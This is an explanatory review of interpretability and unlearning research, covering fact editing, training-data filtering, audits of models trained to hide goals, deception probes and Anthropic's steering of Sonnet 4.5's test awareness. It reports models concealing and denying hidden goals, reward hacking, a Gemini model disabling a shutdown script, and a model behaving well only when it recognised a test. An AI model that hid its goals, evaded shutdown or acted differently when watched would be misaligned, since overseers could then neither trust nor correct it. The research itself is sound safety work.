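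After training guided by attribution patching, the models never gave the right answer to the original prompt but still chose it in 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions. We would expect this if the training had blocked one route to the answer but left the fact in place. Training the lookup layers worked for both the original prompt and the multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model worked almost as well but lowered the MMLU score by about two points.

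None of the retained athletes plays basketball, so a model that only avoided the word "basketball" would also score well in the first three columns. In a harder task, Guo and colleagues edited models to give different sports for 16 or 64 athletes drawn from all three sports, so avoiding one word would not help. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. One athlete's sport reveals little about another's, so if the models also recover the true sports of the other half, this suggests that the original facts were still in the weights.

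As much as 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After edits guided by output tracing, classifiers could still identify the original sport of almost every athlete at some point in the early layers. Edits to the lookup layers left the least of this information for classifiers to detect.

But these figures mainly show that output tracing identified poor targets. In the relearning test, training the whole model, all MLP layers or a random selection did nearly as well as targeting fact lookup. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the answers returned with any method, so the test barely distinguished the methods. The contrast between 63% and 20% therefore overstates the case for knowing exactly where lookup happens.

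### Whether the choice of weights matters

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, examined the assumption behind all localized unlearning, that removing knowledge requires changing particular weights. They had models forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared three methods of choosing which weights to change with a random selection. On a score that combines forgetting with retention, the random selection reached 0.529 and the three methods between 0.491 and 0.525. The three methods therefore brought no benefit over random selection, though the best of them scored too close to it to call random selection clearly better.

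Those methods might have picked the wrong weights, so Lee and colleagues ran a controlled experiment comparing the correct region with random ones. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, changing random regions worked equally well. Lee and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to succeed. Similarly, tracing is little help in predicting where an edit will work.

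Boglioni and colleagues reached a different conclusion using models in which they had chosen where to store the facts. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 fictional people. They divided the people into six groups. Text about each group could change only its own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random from almost the whole network, while ordinary text could change any weight.

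Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details but mostly missed the weights that held them, and the information could resurface. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple unlearning method to those weights, it removed the details thoroughly and made them much harder to recover.

The two results may be compatible. Lee and colleagues looked at the balance between forgetting and retention, whereas Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge came back. Perhaps edits to many different sets of weights can change an answer, but only a few of those edits remove the knowledge behind it. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

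The LACUNA models also make precise removal easier than usual, because they store the details to forget and the details to keep in separate weights. In an ordinary model, superposition would make many facts share the same weights. Boglioni and colleagues knew the correct weights only because they had chosen them, and none of the existing methods they tested could find those weights with useful precision. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) instead treats the choice of weights to update as a separate decision, which may need to change as unlearning proceeds.

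### Removing everything about one person

Hazardous or private knowledge usually consists of more than one fact. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) adapted model editing to remove everything a model knows about an entity, such as the actor Jackie Chan. They collect facts about him from Wikidata, turn them into prompts, and add reworded versions. For each prompt, an optimiser searches for a change to the internal vector that makes the model answer "Unknown". Separate edits for his birthplace and his films can change the weights in conflicting ways, so a penalty keeps the modified vectors close to one another.

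The method then updates W₂ in several MLP layers:

Δ = R K_fᵀ (K_r K_rᵀ + K_f K_fᵀ)⁻¹

K_f contains the keys for the prompts about the actor, taken at the last token of his name. K_r contains keys from ordinary text, whose outputs should stay the same. R is the difference between the desired and current outputs for K_f. The update is a compromise between changing the outputs for K_f and preserving those for K_r.

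Han and colleagues tested the method on TOFU and on RWKU, a benchmark about real people. They measured whether the model stopped giving the facts, still withheld them when asked different questions, and kept its other knowledge. The method made the model forget more reliably than earlier unlearning and editing methods did, and needed only tens of prompts per entity.

These tests measure the model's answers, so they can't show whether the old associations are gone. An edit that produces "Unknown" might overwrite them, or it might leave them intact and activate the signal that marks a name as unfamiliar. Holmov and colleagues recovered most of the original answers after ROME and MEMIT edits, and the same kind of test would help determine which happened here. Edits at the actor's name may also miss facts stored in the other direction, such as a link from the film "Rush Hour" to its star.

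### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

Knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove has often been recovered. Boglioni and colleagues cite several studies of this, and take them as evidence that the methods had hidden the knowledge without erasing it. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them, and the developer can't take back the copies.

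O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning the material in the first place. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents with a keyword list, and in some versions they then used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training set, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

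The filtered models were tested with questions about harmless facts that serve as a proxy for dangerous ones. The original multiple-choice test was a poor measure because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a stricter version that didn't show the options, the filtered models scored at chance.

The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topic, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. The difference makes sense if those safeguards mostly suppress or block stored facts, because further training then only has to restore access to them. A filtered model has to learn the associations from scratch, which takes many exposures.

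Filtering also has limits. The developer has to choose the topics before training, and people with legitimate uses for the knowledge lose it too. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still answer when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal representations of hazardous text, reduced this ability, so the two methods complement each other. Even together, they did not withstand every attack the researchers tried.

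### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied data filtering to a much larger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit its usefulness for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's comparison on a test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
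| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered | 81.0% |
| Comparable version without filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering prevented 9.5 points of a 57.2-point gain, about a sixth. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three simulated networks and found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

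The effect was small partly because Moonshot AI filtered late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed security-related material from an intermediate training stage and from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks, but kept the general coding tasks.

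Hacking also depends less on recalling specific facts than the biology in *Deep Ignorance* does. Moonshot's test supplies the program's source code and a short hint, so a model can succeed mostly by analysing them. Much of that ability comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The CTC Sentinel article describes the same difficulty in chemistry, where the competence that makes a model useful to a chemist also lets it understand explosives.

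## What tracing a computation offers safety research

A developer who filters training data or unlearns a topic has to check whether the knowledge is gone. Asking the model isn't enough, because a model that withholds a fact can answer "I don't know" just as a model that lacks it would, and a model with a hidden goal can deny it in the same words as a model without one. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares questioning a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

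A model that uses a fact has to represent it somewhere, even if it never states the fact, so an explanation of the model's internals might distinguish cases that produce identical outputs. Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would detect tendencies to deceive or seek power. He also hopes that looking inside models will show what dangerous knowledge they have.

### From "Paris" to dangerous reasoning

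Success in tracing the Eiffel Tower to Paris supports this hope only if four further claims hold:

1. Looking up a one-word fact is similar enough to long reasoning that the same methods work on both.
2. An explanation of part of the computation is enough to judge the model.
3. Findings from small or specially trained models carry over to the most capable ones.
4. If a trace shows no dangerous reasoning, that is evidence that there is none.

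Recall is unusually convenient to trace because the researcher knows the right answer, and so has a logit to measure and a clean run to patch from. A plan to deceive someone has no single correct token and may develop over thousands of words, many of which the model writes down. Reading that text can then be more useful than tracing the computation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its tasks. The model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. The team didn't have to examine the model's activations to resolve this. They stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

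Written reasoning may not stay this informative. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) cites reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that some training accidentally put pressure on models' written reasoning. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing anything down.

In one respect, recall may be harder to explain than reasoning. Reasoning can have meaningful intermediate steps, like the Texas features in the Dallas example, but pure memorisation may have none. So researchers' failure to explain how a model looks up an athlete's sport doesn't imply that its plans are equally hard to explain.

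One well-tested mechanism may be enough to show that a model is lying, but to show that it never lies, researchers would have to explain nearly everything it computes. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but believes that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. If so, the known features are at most about 3% of the total. Such gaps can matter in fact recall, because a model can often retrieve a fact by a second route after researchers block the one they found.

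Researchers can best test the other two claims, about scale and about empty traces, on models in which they planted the hidden information themselves and so know what it is.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that never appeared in its training data. The second followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender but claimed not to know the user's gender.

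A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. In some trials, it also received information from inside the secret-keeping model, such as the top words from the logit lens or the most distinctive features from a sparse autoencoder. To find distinctive features, Cywiński and colleagues used

score = average activation on the prompt × log(1 ÷ share of ordinary text that activates the feature)

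A feature with an average activation of 2 scores about 13.8 (using natural logarithms) if it is active on one token in a thousand, but only 1.4 if it is active on half of all tokens. This scoring removes features that respond to almost any text.

On ordinary questions, the internal information helped the auditor in most settings. The same kind of information from the original model, before it learned the secret, barely helped, so the benefit came from the secret rather than the auditor's general knowledge.

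When the auditor asked for the secret directly, a much simpler method, called prefilling, worked better. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They also had the model write the user's next message, since it had been trained to hide the secret only when writing as the assistant. Such methods revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They did poorly on the secret word, partly because training had suppressed that English word, and worked notably better when the researchers asked for it in another language. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped with the instruction and the gender, but less.

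Cywiński and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a model can refuse to discuss its secret without retrieving it, so the secret was active in only a fraction of the refusals. An empty trace therefore doesn't show that a model has no hidden knowledge, because a trace covers one run and the model may hold knowledge that the run doesn't use. To find a fact by tracing, the auditor has to choose a prompt that requires the model to use it.

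The experiment also shows how easily results from specially trained models can mislead. In an earlier version, the researchers trained two of the models only on text related to the secret, which biased the activations towards the secret everywhere and made the internal methods look unrealistically good. They later mixed in ten times as much unrelated text to prevent this. Secrets that arise during the long training of a commercial model may leave an even weaker trace.

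### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

Auditors usually don't know what kind of secret to look for, which makes their task harder. Anthropic tested this situation in a 2025 auditing game. One team trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. Four other teams investigated the model without being told the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. According to Amodei, some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but one game with four teams can't show how many would have succeeded without those tools.

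AuditBench allows repeated comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that described the model as having it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models.

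The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool, then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
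| Prefilled replies, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Their advantage came from a helper model that wrote varied prompts and ran them all. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that use a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered success by about 3.5 points. Steering was harmful because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

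Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. For one target that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without them and 8 of 16 with them, because it got ideas for questions from features about AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two prompting tools.

These results depend on the investigator as well as the tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator, Haiku 4.5, kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features. The autoencoder and the logit lens also read activations from only 50 general prompts, so they could easily have missed behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. AuditBench therefore gives better evidence about what internal tools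 add to an automated audit today than about how much information the activations contain.

### When the method already has the answer

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more impressive result for internal methods. The procedure uses a sparse autoencoder and activation patching to find features associated with a fact that a model isn't stating, verifies that these features affect the answer, and then strengthens them so that the model states the fact. The paper reports an average accuracy of 84.7% across three test sets, including one on deceptive behaviour.

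The procedure uses the correct answer from the start, however. To locate features, it compares prompts that contain the right answer with prompts that contain wrong ones. It then keeps a feature if

[P(right answer, feature increased) − P(right answer, feature decreased)] ÷ (2 × size of the change)

is above a threshold. In other words, it searches for directions that make the model more likely to give an answer the researchers already have. Strengthening those directions and getting that answer doesn't show that the model knew it. ROME finds a vector that makes a model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome in much the same way, and no one concludes that the model secretly believed it.

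An obvious control is to run the whole procedure with a wrong answer in place of the right one. If the model then gives the wrong answer just as readily, the method is inserting answers rather than finding them. Park and colleagues report no such control. Their proof that the features reveal knowledge also has a gap, because a small push raising the answer's probability doesn't imply that a larger push will make it the most probable answer.

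The headline figures are inconsistent too. The detailed results average about 83.1%, and the advantage over the main earlier method is about 9.5 points, not the stated 6.2. Park and colleagues report that false positives fell by 34%, but a fall from 28.4% to 12.7% is 55%. Not all of these errors make the method look better, but they are another reason not to rely on it as evidence that hidden knowledge can be recovered.

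### Probes for deception

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations, like the one that identified athletes' sports from their names. Researchers can train one to recognise deception, and running it takes far less compute than using a second language model to monitor everything the first one does.

Hollinsworth and colleagues look for knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false, so that they don't have to determine what the model intends. They collected 163,016 transcripts, mostly ones in which the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the same text, and trained probes on several large open models. To test a new transcript, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

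The first test of the probes used agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one, so 50% is guessing. In a set of scenarios called SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms, where one probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor. The comparison doesn't include monitors that also read the agent's reasoning, which might have done better.

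The more important test for the safety argument used lies that no reader could recognise from the text. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. With the written reasoning removed, a probe told the two sets of denials apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. Detecting lies from internal evidence would depend on this kind of separation.

Across eight models with hidden goals, the results varied more. The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, just above 80% for two, and 63% for one. The researchers also tested a simple alternative that needs only the model's output probabilities. They asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the probe, so the probe offered no clear advantage for hidden goals. The test included only lies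 that a monitor had recognised from the model's written reasoning, which may have excluded the subtlest ones.

One of the eight models gives another reason not to rely on an empty result. The researchers trained it to steer business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company, Bird Labs, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials when business customers asked about the goal, but only 2% of the same denials when free users asked, at the same rate of false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. An auditor who tested only the free version would probably miss the goal, even though it is in the weights.

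In each model family, the probes did far better on the larger models than on the smallest one. This is more promising for applying internal methods to frontier models than the search for individual attention heads, which became harder between GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. A probe doesn't have to identify the components that produce a signal, so it may be less affected when a larger model spreads the computation over more of them.

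### What a high score can hide

A probe with an AUROC close to 1 can still be a poor alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. Suppose that one run in a thousand is deceptive and that these rates apply to whole runs. Among 100,000 runs, the 2% threshold would catch about 57 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise almost 2,000 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of the alarms would be real.

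That probe also used activations from a different model than the agent it was judging. The agent was a Gemini model, and the researchers replayed its transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe detected how GLM represented the text, so its success is no evidence of access to Gemini's private beliefs.

Even a probe on the right model may have learned something other than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) contrasts AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in a 2025 study with later reports of 0.261 after reinforcement learning and 0.374 for models prompted to deceive. Scores below 0.5 mean the probe ranked examples the wrong way round more often than not. One possible reason is that in many training examples, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for. A probe can learn to recognise either one and get the same training score, and the difference appears only when the task calls for a lie.

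A single probe may also be the wrong goal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the choice of system prompt. Choosing the best general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger gain depends on knowing in advance which type to expect. Hollinsworth and colleagues used much more varied training data and more flexible probes, which may explain their better results on unfamiliar cases.

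### How much of a model must researchers understand?

Probes detect a property without explaining how the model computes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the search for falsifiable explanations of the causal mechanisms in a network, which a probe alone doesn't provide. Researchers disagree about whether safety needs explanations of this kind.

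Nanda and colleagues could not explain the lookup in their athlete experiments, and they took this as evidence against the goal of fully reverse-engineering a model. They argued that later work could pursue a more modest goal by treating the early MLP layers as a closed module, much as researchers already treat the embedding matrix as a table. Researchers would then only need to know which attributes those layers produce and how later layers use them.

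Treating the layers that add facts as a module, without understanding their mechanism, is sensible for studying reasoning but less satisfactory for dangerous knowledge. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it hard to verify that one has found all the facts the layers add. A probe for athletes' sports detects only sports, so researchers can't list everything in the module by testing for the facts they happen to think of.

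Google DeepMind's team moved further in the same direction in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a concrete task related to safety, try the simplest methods first, and measure success on the task. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, largely by making their reconstructions more accurate, but found that this accuracy was a poor measure of usefulness. For example, the team had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were good, however, at discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as the features for known and unknown entities.

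Nanda (2025) presented his team's change of approach in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of interpretability is "probably dead". The team, however, can't rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with more time, and thinks some researchers should keep trying.

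Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. He quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of the field, who often says AI systems are grown more than they are built. Because nobody designed their mechanisms, nobody can predict what they will do in new situations. If researchers could see the mechanisms, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time. Amodei expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. On AuditBench, where researchers planted the problems, the best tool of any kind found 58% of them.

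Hendrycks and Hiscott give the sceptics' view in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. They doubt that anyone can compress a model's weights, which can fill terabytes, into an explanation short enough to understand. They expect the compression to lose the rare cases, where many of the dangers are. They also cite methods for highlighting the important parts of an image, some of which gave almost the same picture after researchers had replaced layers of the network with random numbers. Their other example is a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which took months to find and explained the behaviour less well when the format of the question changed slightly.

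The compression argument is a strong objection to explaining a whole model but a weaker one to explaining a single answer. Researchers can describe the path from "Dallas" to "Austin" in a few sentences and test it without understanding the rest of Claude. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer because it applies to any partial explanation used to declare a model safe.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to look inside models, but they favour a top-down approach that finds patterns of activity for properties such as honesty and then strengthens or suppresses them. In practice, this is close to the probes and steering that Google DeepMind's team now recommends, so the two sides disagree less about reading activations than about whether to trace the components that produce them.

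The strongest objection to the pragmatic approach is that it selects for immediate usefulness rather than understanding. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected uses, especially within ten years. Others replied that most progress is incremental, and the team points out that its advice is aimed at a field where curiosity already attracts more than enough people. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that interpretability methods are resource-intensive and have to compete with methods that don't require access to a model's internals, so the work that survives is whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produced any understanding. In factual recall, for example, most of the findings about subject enrichment and attribute extraction would fail a test of immediate usefulness, yet they explain why an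 edit or an unlearning method can pass its tests and still leave the fact in place.

### Internal evidence before a release

The clearest case of internal evidence changing a safety assessment is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the audit as an example for the field to follow. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

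Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for the direction in activation space that represented this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran:

steered vector = original vector − strength × direction for "this is a test"

With the signal weakened, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases, so the perfect score had overstated how well it would behave when it didn't suspect a test. The team didn't need a circuit diagram for this, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple steering vector.

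Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in normal use could be higher than 8%, because the steering only partly removed the awareness. It could also be lower, because steering can cause bad behaviour of its own, as it did when steered AuditBench models confessed to faults they didn't have. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same strength would show how much of the 8% comes from steering itself.

In this audit, internal evidence showed that a reassuring result was unreliable. Showing this requires finding and changing only one relevant mechanism. To show from internal evidence that a model is safe, researchers would need to be confident that no other mechanism matters, and the results on personas, refusals and alternative retrieval paths are all reasons to doubt that.

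Outsiders can rarely check this kind of evidence. Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that external auditors generally could only send prompts to an unreleased model and read its answers. Amodei thinks it is too early for laws to require companies to examine the inside of their models, but he wants companies to disclose how they use interpretability in pre-release tests. Disclosure would let others judge the method, but they would also need access to the activations to repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.
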